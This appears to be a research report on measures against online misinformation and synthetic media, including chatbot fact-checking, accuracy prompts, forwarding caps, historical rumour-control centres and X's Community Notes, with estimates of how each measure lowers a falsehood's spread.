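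Identifying synthetic posts is a weak point of filters that hide them. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors on their clips. The best gave a random synthetic clip a higher score than a random real one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining that detector on clips from a single newer generator raised its average score with one generator, barely changed it with a second and lowered it with a third. If a share f of users switch on a filter that hides a share d of synthetic posts, R for those posts falls by a fraction f × d. For example, if 10% of users adopt a filter that hides half of all synthetic posts, R falls by 5%. Such a filter also hides harmless AI animations and lets through false claims that people made without AI.

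### Asking a chatbot

Asking a chatbot takes less effort than searching, and many people on X now do it publicly by replying to a post and tagging Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same researchers, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok looks almost as good as a second fact-checker, but the fact-checkers themselves often disagreed about these posts.

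Chatbots are worse at judging whether footage is real. In January 2026, Ines Chomnalez and Lea Marchl of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora with the watermarks removed. Gemini failed to identify 78% as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Grok 95%. Wack and Warren found that only 5% of the requests Grok answered on X were about whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% were about whether a claim was true.

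Chatbots do well in some fact-checking tests and badly in others, and timing explains much of the difference. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, all of which NewsGuard had already investigated. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. All of those models corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article.

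Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its count. Google objected that the test used out-of-date Gemini models, and OpenAI objected that it used links to posts instead of the image files. Still, a chatbot that depends on published fact-checks will be least reliable in the first hours after a claim appears, when a second source is also hardest to find.

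Grok's speed makes little difference if people ask late. Bobek and colleagues found that its median reply time was 2.68 minutes, but users asked it to verify a post a median of six hours after the post was published. By then, a typical tweet has already collected most of its impressions. The median reply had only 44 views, so it mainly served the person who asked.

In Renault and colleagues' experiment with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, although Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the answer came from Grok. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that a chatbot's answers could make people worse at telling true headlines from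 false ones.

Checking a doubtful post can also show that it is true. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post someone had questioned, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time. Going by those verdicts, someone who refused to share anything that looked doubtful would hold back about as much true material as false.

### Media-literacy training and prebunking

Short lessons have measurable effects, but most experiments measure what people believe or recognise, not what they share. In a 2020 experiment with several thousand Americans, Guess and colleagues found that reading Facebook's tips for spotting false news reduced the share of false headlines people rated as accurate from 32% to 24%. The effect was smaller but still present some weeks later. The same tips helped a highly educated online sample in India but made no measurable difference in a rural sample there.

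Prebunking, also called inoculation, often uses harmless examples of a manipulation technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices in six experiments with 6,464 people, then ran them as YouTube ads. Among 22,632 users who answered a test question within about a day, those who had seen a video were roughly 5% better on average at recognizing the technique. In a series of experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded faster. Reminders made the effects last longer.

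Some of the apparent gain from inoculation games and media-literacy lessons may be general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on the games and found that players rated more news as false without getting better at telling true from false. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which media-literacy lessons lowered belief in true information as well as false.

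How much training slows the spread of falsehoods depends on how many people it reaches as well as how well it works. If training reaches a share q of the population and reduces each trained person's chance of sharing a falsehood by a share e, R falls by q × e. In the American result above, belief fell by a quarter. Even if sharing fell by as much, training 10% of people would lower R by only 2.5%. Kotnis and Kuri (2014), in *Cost Effective Rumor Containment in Social Networks*, modelled the choice between training more people and training them better on a limited budget. They concluded that training more people was the better investment when costs rise in proportion to each person's number of contacts.

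Courses reach few people. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) describes Learn to Discern, a programme in Ukraine, as a prominent example of such a course. It taught 15,000 citizens in 2015 and 2016, fewer than one in a thousand Ukrainians. Advertisements reach many more. Roozenbeek and colleagues' YouTube campaign showed a video to about 5.4 million people, of whom nearly a million watched at least 30 seconds, but this required a platform and somebody to pay for the advertising.

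### Who adopts these habits

Evidence on habits similar to the second-source rule suggests that many people who try them voluntarily don't keep them up. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the people who tagged Grok in the first months after its launch on X did so only once. Asking a single question is far less than applying a rule to every post, though some of these people may have turned to other chatbots in private, and the habit may have grown since.

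The rule's effect also depends on who follows it. The compliance calculation assumes that followers would otherwise have spread as much as anyone else. If they would have produced only a share s of the onward sharing, R falls to (1 − s)R, however numerous they are. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched more than 660,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 0.3% of them posted 80% of the links to fake-news sites during the 2020 election. People who post such links day after day seem unlikely to be the first to adopt the second-source rule, although the study didn't test this. If everybody else adopted it, most of those links would still appear, but fewer people would pass them on.

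## Prompts, delays and forwarding caps built into platforms

A platform can build a pause into its share button and so reach people who would never pause on their own. The user still decides whether to share. Prompts and pauses lower R by making people less likely to share what they see, and forwarding caps lower it by limiting how many people each share reaches.

| Measure | What the user sees | Step it changes | How it lowers R |
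|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | A question or reminder about accuracy, usually not attached to a particular post | Later decisions about what to share | Fewer people who see a falsehood pass it on |
| "Read before you share" screen | A pop-up suggesting that they open the article first | Between pressing the button and posting | Some people cancel |
| Pause before reposting | A pop-up asking them to reflect, explain or answer a quiz | Between pressing the button and posting | Some people cancel |
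| Forwarding cap | A limit on how many chats they can select | Choosing who receives the message | Each sharer reaches fewer people |

A forwarding cap works without the user's cooperation, so it is less of a mixed measure than the others.

### Accuracy prompts in surveys

People often share headlines they would not call true if asked. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were willing to share them only 6 points more often. For example, 16% of Republicans rated a headline about "migrant caravaners" arrested with suicide vests as accurate, but 51% would consider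 sharing it.

In three further experiments, some participants began by rating the accuracy of a single non-political headline. They were then less willing to share false political headlines than people who had not done so, and about as willing to share true ones. In another experiment, 710 people rated the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and colleagues estimate from this that inattention explains 51% of the sharing of false headlines, mistaken belief 33%, and willingness to share known falsehoods 16%. If people behaved as they said they would, asking them to rate the accuracy of every post before sharing it could roughly halve R for falsehoods like these.

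An occasional reminder does much less. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments that their group had run with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines from 0.34 to 0.31, or by about 10%, and left true headlines at about 0.40. Pennycook and Rand also report a 72% improvement in "sharing discernment", the gap between the two averages. That percentage is high because the gap was tiny at first, but R depends on the 10% drop for false headlines.

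Prompts also work best on headlines that already look false. Across 15 of the experiments, the correlation between how accurate a headline seemed and how a prompt changed its sharing averaged 0.77. This seriously limits the use of prompts against synthetic media, because reminding people to think about accuracy will not help much if a fake still looks real after they have thought about it.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

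Other researchers have replicated the effect of these prompts but questioned how long it lasts and whether it extends to American conservatives. In Pennycook and Rand's data, the effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines, then held steady for the rest of a session of 20 to 30 headlines. In the studies that checked attention, a third of participants failed most of the checks, and the prompts had no significant effect on those participants.

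Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on conservatives analysed the evidence together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which covers 21 studies and 27,828 people. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis, but the most-tested prompt, which asks people to rate the accuracy of a single headline, worked less well for them than for Democrats.

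Effects on live platforms have been smaller than in surveys. Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, asking them to rate one headline. They randomised the date of each message to compare recent recipients with people still waiting. Over the 24 hours after a message, the average quality of the news sites users linked to rose by 0.007 from a baseline of 0.34, on a scale where Breitbart scores 0.16 and the *New York Times* 0.93. That is a rise of 2.1%, or 4.8% excluding days when the user would not have tweeted anyway. The improvement came from plain retweets, not from posts with an added comment.

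*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two much larger trials. In the first, Meta's researchers studied 33 million American Facebook users for three weeks in early 2023, replacing an average of 3.2 ordinary ads per user in the treatment group with reminders about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the chance of sharing any in the hour after the first reminder fell by 2.6%. The researchers detected no effect on other users, and none over the full three weeks even on recent sharers. If a reminder works only during the browsing session in which it appears, about one a week would not affect most sessions.

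The second trial ran from October 2021 to April 2022 and used Twitter ads to show people about three reminders a day. It covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or conspiratorial content, or hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest. The treatment group shared 3.7% less of such material than the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw any ads, and the estimated reduction for those people was 6.3%. A separate experiment with 81,290 less active users found no effect. The share of users' tweets that were low-quality did not fall significantly, so it is unclear how far the reminders reduced low-quality sharing specifically rather than sharing in general.

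These percentages do not translate exactly into R, but a generous estimate can assume that the Facebook effect applied to everyone's sharing and never wore off. A cascade with an R of 0.90 would then average 8.1 sharers instead of 10, and a falsehood with an R of 2 would reach 78% of the population instead of 80%. With the larger Twitter effect, the figures would be 6.4 sharers and 76%. Prompts of this strength can shrink the spread of falsehoods that were already dying out, but they barely affect those that are spreading well. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) reports simulations of Italian Twitter in which accuracy prompts given to every user hardly changed the wider debate.

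Ads are a weak way to deliver a prompt, because people can scroll past them. Hause Lin, who led the trials, says in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) that prompts designed to reach more people for longer could have a much bigger effect. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports stronger results from longer prompts in surveys, but notes that the surveys may have included none of the people who share very large amounts of misinformation. Those people account for most of the links to fake-news sites, so the average effect on survey participants might not predict the effect on total sharing.

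### Interrupting the act of sharing

A pop-up at the moment of sharing is much harder to miss. *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020) tested a demanding version with 501 Americans. Everyone rated how likely they were to share 24 headlines, but one group first had to explain in writing how they knew each headline was true or false.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the average likelihood of sharing false headlines was 2.11 without the explanation and 1.79 with it, a 29% fall when measured from the scale's minimum of 1. The share of people who were likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57% to 39%. The average for true headlines was almost the same in both groups, at 2.17 and 2.20.

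Explaining reduced participants' intentions to share by 36% for new false headlines but by only 21% for those they had seen earlier in the experiment, again measured from the bottom of the scale. A pause would therefore probably do most good the first time someone sees a falsehood. Fazio's experiment doesn't show whether the delay or the thinking caused the effect, because people who explained their answers took longer and also considered whether the headline was true. It is also unclear whether people in a hurry would write an explanation for every post they wanted to share.

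*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (Suzuki and Inaba, 2025) tested lighter pop-ups on mock posts designed to provoke anger about conflicts between men and women or between generations. Of people about to share a false post, 77.9% still did so after a prompt that imitated those platforms already use. The figure was 66.3% for the most effective alternative, which showed a chart of the emotions in the post and asked people to imagine their followers smiling as they read it. If real users responded the same way, R would fall by 22% with the platform-style prompt and by 34% with the alternative.

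Suzuki and Inaba would show their pop-up only on posts with a high anger score. A platform could do this without deciding what is true, but the pop-up would also interrupt people sharing accurate reports of things that deserve their anger.

In June 2020, X, then called Twitter, introduced a "read before you share" screen that suggests opening an article before reposting it. The user can repost anyway, add a comment or cancel by tapping elsewhere. The screen can help when a headline misrepresents the article. It is much less useful for synthetic video, where there may be no article to open. Watching the fake French coup video to the end, for example, would not have left a viewer better informed.

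Twitter also tried replacing the ordinary retweet with a "quote tweet", which asked users to write a comment before sharing. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) say in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* that the trial had limited success. They also complain that platforms reveal so little about how they test such changes that outside researchers can hardly study them.

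### Friction with and without learning

Jahn and colleagues used a simulation to test whether making sharing harder improves what people share. Each of 1,000 simulated users has a feed of the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. Users write a new post half the time and reshare one from their feed the other half. Each post has a quality score and an unrelated score for how engaging it is. Initially, a user's chance of picking a post to reshare is proportional to how engaging the post is.

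The friction setting, f, is the chance that a prompt stops a user who is about to reshare. The learning setting, ℓ, is the chance that a user who has seen such a prompt chooses the next post by quality instead of engagement.

Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts but left their average quality unchanged. This follows from the assumption that the prompt stops good and bad posts equally often. When f was 10% and everybody learned, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When ℓ was 50%, it reached 0.41.

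More friction did not raise quality further. Jahn and colleagues explain that people who have learned to recognise quality can't use the skill if prompts keep stopping them from sharing. A simulated user also needs only one prompt to learn the skill for the rest of the run. At a friction setting of 10%, the average user sees a prompt within about 20 actions, so there are soon almost no users left to teach.

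Learning seems to be much less durable in real users than in simulated ones. The Facebook reminders had a detectable effect in the following hour but not over three weeks. The simulated users who learn can also perceive a post's quality directly, which people looking at synthetic media often can't. Even with these advantages, the correlation between quality and popularity in the simulation never rose above 0.14.

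The 10% setting is also more intrusive than it sounds, because the 10% includes only prompts that stop someone from resharing. If 22% of people cancel when prompted, as with Suzuki and Inaba's platform-style prompt, a platform has to show the prompt on about 45% of reshares to stop 10% of them.

In a 2025 paper in *npj Complexity*, Jahn and colleagues propose short quizzes on a platform's rules, which might teach people more than a reminder does. The next step at the time was a test in real-world settings, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025).

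### Forwarding caps

WhatsApp lets users forward a message to at most five chats at a time. Since 2020, it has lowered that limit to one chat for messages that people have already forwarded many times. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the participants can read them, it can't check their content as Facebook does, but it can still cap forwarding by counting forwards.

A cap can reduce R considerably without affecting most users. Suppose that nine in ten people who forward a message choose three chats and the tenth chooses 40. A limit of five would lower the average from 6.7 chats to 3.2, cutting R by about half. However, a chat can be a group with hundreds of members, and the cap only delays a determined user, who can forward the same message again to five more chats.

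In 2019, Philipe Melo and colleagues modelled these limits on networks of public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that they could slow a message considerably but could not stop highly contagious content from spreading. The formulas for R explain why. Lowering R from 6 to 3 reduces the final audience only from nearly everyone to 94% of the population. But while there are still plenty of new people to reach, a message needs about 13 generations of forwarding instead of eight to reach a million sharers in a single generation. If each generation takes an hour, the cap allows about five more hours for a correction to arrive. Unlike an automatic halt on a fast-growing post, the cap does not depend on detecting the growth first.

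Caps can also improve the accuracy of what people receive. Jahn and colleagues cite a model by Matthew Jackson, Suraj Malladi and David McAdams in which messages can change, by accident or on purpose, whenever someone passes them on. Limiting either depth (how many times people can relay a message) or breadth (how many people each person can send it to) raises the ratio of true messages to false ones. Messages that pass through fewer people have fewer chances to become distorted.

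Suppose a message starts out true, everyone who receives it passes it on, and each time it is passed on there is a 10% chance that it becomes permanently false.

| Recipients per person | Times people can relay it | Copies received | Share still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 363 | 62% |
| 2 | 5 | 62 | 65% |
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 76% |

Both caps raise the share of true copies, but in this example the depth cap raises it much more. Both also greatly reduce the number of people who hear the true version.

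A forwarding cap gives true messages an advantage over false ones only if true messages turn false as people pass them on. A synthetic video is false from the start, and forwarding it normally sends an identical copy. A cap can still reduce the number of people who receive the video, but it doesn't favor a true video over a fake one with the same R. Captions and retold stories fit the model better because people rewrite them.

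### True and urgent news

Like the second-source rule, friction that affects all posts equally can reduce the spread of a true report more than that of a more contagious falsehood. Jahn and colleagues' simulation does not capture this because its model has no link between quality and engagement, so low-quality posts are no more contagious than others.

Accuracy prompts are more selective. In the Facebook trial, people who had recently shared misinformation posted about 3% less of it in the hour after a reminder. Their other posts fell by an estimated 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. But because prompts discourage people from sharing whatever looks inaccurate, they could also reduce sharing of true reports that are very surprising. Most of the survey experiments used headlines from ordinary political and COVID-19 news, so they give little indication of what would happen in the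 first hour of a disaster.

Delays also add up along a chain of sharers. A one-minute pause matters little to each person, but after ten reshares the news arrives ten minutes late. Forwarding caps can be worse in an emergency. If each forward is limited to five chats, someone who wants to send an evacuation warning to 40 chats has to forward it eight times.

### Repeated prompts

Platforms would have to show accuracy prompts often, because each one wears off quickly, and people may learn to ignore something they see every day. The best evidence on this comes from the Twitter trial, in which Lin and Pennycook's team rotated 50 videos to keep people from tuning them out. The effect did not weaken over campaigns lasting between 8 and 22 days. The trial did not test showing the same message throughout or running a campaign for months.

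Users are more likely to tire of a pop-up than an ad because the pop-up blocks something they are trying to do. Neither Fazio nor Suzuki and Inaba measured what happens after weeks of use, when closing the window may have become automatic. Platforms could show fewer prompts by limiting them to people who recently shared misinformation, or to periods such as elections and disasters. Lin and Pennycook suggest both, but warn that users may see targeting individuals as discriminatory.

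Platforms also have a commercial reason to avoid slowing people down. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that platforms often favour efficiency over deliberation to maximise advertising revenue and engagement. Lin told Glauser that in a related experiment in Nigeria, celebrity messages against ethnic hatred made people less likely to share hateful posts but also reduced their time on Twitter.

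## Corrections written and spread by users

To correct a falsehood, somebody must notice it, find out the facts and get them to the people who heard it. A prompt or a forwarding cap can slow a falsehood without anyone explaining what is wrong with it. Americans organised corrections through newspapers in the 1940s and by telephone in the 1960s. X now organises them through Community Notes.

### Newspaper clinics and telephone centres

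In March 1942, the *Boston Herald* launched a column that debunked wartime rumours. More than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada ran such "rumor clinics" during the war, according to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II ‘Rumor Clinics’ Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* (2020) describes how the Boston clinic worked. Readers sent in rumours, and volunteer "rumor wardens" listened for more in places such as cafes and hair salons. Each Sunday the paper printed a rumour alongside a contradicting fact from a local expert. Harvard psychologists led by Gordon Allport and Robert Knapp explained why such stories appealed to people.

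Critics complained that the columns gave rumours a larger audience. According to Fard and Lingeswaran's *Misinformation Battle Revisited* (2020), the same concern led the government to withdraw from an early plan to supervise the clinics, and its own campaigns published facts but rarely mentioned the rumours they were meant to counter.

Allport and his co-author Leo Postman wrote in 1947 that it was hard to measure whether the clinics had reduced the spread of rumours, but that the clinics seemed to have made people more "rumor conscious". That had been the clinics' aim. Knapp said in The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic* that disproving every rumour would be impossible. The clinics may therefore have worked more like prebunking than a way to stop particular rumours, which could circulate for days before the next column appeared.

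Telephone centres were much quicker. At least 97 American cities set up "rumor control centers" during the civil rights era, according to a count by the writer Terry Ann Knopf cited in CityLab (2015). *Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969) describes the one in Chicago, which residents could call at any hour during the unrest that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. Staff in the affected areas phoned in reports, while others monitored calls to the police and fire departments. When nobody knew what was happening on a block, an operator used a directory sorted by address to phone residents there. Typists wrote up each new fact, and copies reached every operator within two or three minutes. Time magazine reported that a caller in Seattle warned of a gang of young black men with clubs on a street corner, and that the city's centre found they were a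 junior baseball team waiting for a bus.

These centres could check some rumours in minutes, but they corrected only the people who called. Chicago's took more than 35,000 calls in the week after King's death. Even if every call came from a different person, that would be only about 1% of the city's population. According to CityLab, callers were mainly white suburbanites who lived far from the unrest, while black residents tended to rely on people they knew. Black residents had reason to distrust a line run by the authorities, because police could use the calls to monitor or arrest suspected agitators. In Los Angeles, two local activists from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People founded an independent centre in 1968 and sent volunteers to see what was happening. One of the founders, Celes King III, considered it remarkably effective, but there is no independent measurement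 of its effect.

### Why a late correction struggles

Even a quick check can come too late. During unrest in Tampa, Florida, in 1967, news agencies reported that rioters had killed a deputy sheriff. Within half an hour, reporters found that he had died of a heart attack, but Webb writes that the city was in turmoil by then.

Models in which a correction competes with a rumour show why a short delay can matter so much. *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2011) models a falsehood that starts with one person. Everyone who accepts it has one chance to persuade each of their contacts. After r steps, somebody detects the falsehood and persuades a few chosen people of the truth, which then spreads the same way. People keep whichever version they accept first, and if both would persuade them at the same step, they accept the truth.

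Suppose that a falsehood and its correction are equally persuasive and that each new believer convinces two more people in the next step. After five steps the falsehood has 63 believers, 32 of whom are about to pass it on. If one person starts spreading the correction at that point, the falsehood has 32 times as many active spreaders. Both groups double at each step, so the ratio holds until everyone has heard one version, and the correction reaches only about 3% of the population. To win over half of those who have not yet heard either version, the correction would have to start with 32 people, or with 1,024 if it started after ten steps.

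Choosing well which users start a correction can make up for some of the lost time. Budak and colleagues prove that finding the best ones is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. In their tests on regional Facebook networks, however, rules of thumb did nearly as well in most cases as a much slower step-by-step search.

*An Efficient Randomized Algorithm for Rumor Blocking in Online Social Networks* (Tong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) models a falsehood and a correction that start spreading at the same time. If both reach someone at once, that person believes the falsehood. Chance determines which links between users will carry a message, and anyone the falsehood can reach over those links ends up believing it unless the correction starts closer to them. If the correction starts r steps late, it has to start more than r links closer. For someone three links from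 the original falsehood, a correction that begins three steps late can't arrive first, wherever it starts.

These results depend on the assumption that people never change their minds. *Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a model in which people can switch between believing the rumour, believing the truth and being uncertain, so a late correction can still persuade people who believed the rumour. The paper proves two conditions under which the rumour dies out, regardless of when the correction starts. Both require people to lose interest in the rumour at least as fast as it can spread among those who are uncertain. Such a rumour would die out without any correction, so the proofs do not establish that the truth can stop a rumour that would otherwise keep spreading.

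Yang and colleagues still recommend publishing a convincing account of the truth as early as possible. Speed also matters on social media because people may share a post before they change their minds about it, and their followers may see the post without ever learning that they no longer believe it.

### How a Community Note reaches a post

A Community Note appears on the post itself, so people see the correction with the falsehood, and it does not have to spread separately. But X shows the note only after users have written and rated it.

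Any X user can volunteer as a contributor, but volunteers must earn a sufficient score as raters before they can write notes (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*). A contributor who thinks a post is misleading selects one or more reasons, such as altered media or a factual error, and writes a short explanation, usually with a link to a source. The note starts as "Needs More Ratings", and other contributors rate how helpful it is.

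X's software then looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It doesn't ask raters about their politics, but infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. In its basic form, the software tries to explain each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and they fall into two camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1. If everybody gives a note a 1, its helpfulness must be 0.5. If one camp gives it a 1 and the other gives it a 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 explains the ratings, and its helpfulness is zero. X publishes a note only when its helpfulness is high enough. When only one camp has rated a note, either helpfulness or viewpoint could explain the ratings. The software favours viewpoint, so X usually doesn't publish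 the note until the other camp has rated it too.

This addresses a weakness of the telephone centres, which mostly served one side of a divided public. But many notes never get enough agreement. Borenstein and colleagues counted 1.5 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. Raters found 135,000 helpful and 51,000 unhelpful, and the remaining 1.3 million had no verdict.

### What a note prevents

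Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. X eventually showed notes on 6,757 of them. Because these posts may have differed from the rest in popularity or in how fast they spread, the researchers compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights to match as closely as possible the noted post's history of views, likes, replies, reposts, author follower count and cascade shape before its note appeared.

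Any gap that opened over the next 48 hours is an estimate of the note's effect. As a check, the researchers treated each note as if it had appeared an hour early. They found no effect during that hour, which suggests the controls were a good match.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's life | Share that would have come after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% | 25% |
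| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% | 32% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% | 41% |

The last column follows from the other two. If notes prevented 46.1% of the reposts that would have come after they appeared, and this lowered total reposts by 11.6%, then those later reposts would have made up about 25% (11.6/46.1) of the total without notes. Even a note that immediately stopped all reposting could therefore have cut the total by only about a quarter.

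Notes work mainly by making viewers less willing to share. After a note was added, views fell by 13.5% and reposts by 46.1%, so reposts per view fell by about 38%. In X's own earlier randomised test, users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post if it carried a note, a similar but smaller effect. If a note were present from the start and lowered R by 25–34%, a falsehood with an R of 2 would reach between 44% and 58% of the population instead of 80%.

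Slaughter and colleagues also found that notes shortened chains of reposts by more than would be expected from the drop in the number of reposts. Notes may therefore have less influence on the followers of a post's author than on people further along the chain, who are less likely to share the author's views.

How much a note achieved depended heavily on when it appeared:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
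|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

For notes in the fastest group, the same division implies that about half of all reposts were still to come when the note appeared, so these posts evidently kept spreading for much longer than a typical tweet. The table does not prove that speeding up a slow note would double its effect, because posts that attract notes quickly may differ in other ways. In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies after the note than their controls did. Critics of the wartime clinics had worried that corrections would draw more attention to falsehoods.

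Notes seem to work particularly well on images and video. They reduced later reposts by 50.7% for posts with one image and 45.6% for posts with one video, compared with 37.9% for text-only posts. The effect was among the largest when contributors cited altered media as a reason for the note. These results are encouraging for synthetic media, but the data come from early 2023, when AI-generated video was much less convincing, and the altered media category includes ordinary edited photographs.

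Most posts with proposed notes never displayed one. If those posts were on average as popular as the ones that did, notes reduced reposts across all posts with proposed notes by only about 2%. This figure may understate the benefit, because the estimates apply to posts that stay up, and Borenstein and colleagues cite evidence that notes make authors more likely to delete a misleading post.

This small overall reduction helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that engagement with misleading posts did not fall significantly after X made notes visible to all users. Slaughter and colleagues cite other work by Chuai's team, which compared reposts before and after individual notes appeared and estimated reductions of 46–55% for the same months of 2023. Both findings can be right because most misleading posts never display a note, and those that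 do have already collected most of their reposts. A note can therefore nearly halve a post's remaining spread while having little effect on misleading posts as a whole. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) also suggest in *The Synthetic Media Shift* that the first study probably found no significant effect because notes appeared too late.

### Where the hours go

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, measured the two stages of the delay separately for 30,791 English-language notes written on health posts up to August 2025.

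| | Post to first note | First note to first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | Up to 3.4 hours | Up to 3.6 hours |
| Median | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Slowest quarter | 23.0 hours or more | 18.4 hours or more |
| Slowest tenth | 49.1 hours or more | 76.4 hours or more |

Adding the medians gives a typical wait of 17.6 hours, after which raters may still find the note unhelpful. But 87.9% of these notes never received a verdict. Raters found 2,971 of them helpful, so X showed fewer than one in ten to the public. People with differing views may have been unable to agree on the claims, or too few people may have rated the notes. More raters would solve a shortage of ratings but not a disagreement, and Wu and colleagues' figures do not distinguish between the two.

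Slaughter and colleagues report that X has shortened the time its software takes to run and display notes since 2023. The figures on health posts combine several years, so they may overstate the current delay. However, Bobek and colleagues found a median delay of 21 hours for posts that users had asked Grok about in 2025, which does not suggest that notes now arrive quickly.

### Notes on synthetic images and video

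Chrysidis and colleagues assembled CONVEX, a dataset that pairs notes with the posts they are about. It contains 66,135 pairs for images and 86,131 for videos, from notes written between January 2021 and January 2026. The researchers used keywords and an AI model, Gemma 3, to classify each item as AI-generated, edited, or miscaptioned (genuine footage with a misleading description). When they checked 600 items by hand, they agreed with 87–95% of the classifications, depending on the type.

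AI-generated posts waited longest for a first note but were more likely to get a verdict:

| | Median wait for first note | Posts with a verdict on at least one note | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated video | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 81.4% |
| Edited video | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| AI-generated image | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 69.4% |
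| Edited image | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 66.8% |

The difference in agreement is clear for video but very small for images. It may be easier for people with opposing politics to agree that AI produced a clip than to agree on what a genuine clip means. Chrysidis and colleagues also describe agreement on AI-generated media as quicker, but they measured how many notes a post needed before one received a verdict, which was 1.26 for AI-generated videos and 1.41 for miscaptioned ones. They did not report the time from first note to verdict by type, so it is unclear whether AI-generated videos make up for their slow start.

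A delay in correcting a post matters more when the post is popular. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as in the whole dataset, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Miscaptioned posts were slightly less common among viral posts. But the dataset includes only posts that attracted a note, so if contributors tend to overlook unpopular AI-generated posts, it will overstate how often AI-generated posts go viral.

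AI-generated posts also drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned ones did. This could limit the effect of a note, which reduces reposts much more than views. If X's recommendation system keeps showing a popular fake to new people, discouraging viewers from reposting it removes only part of its audience.

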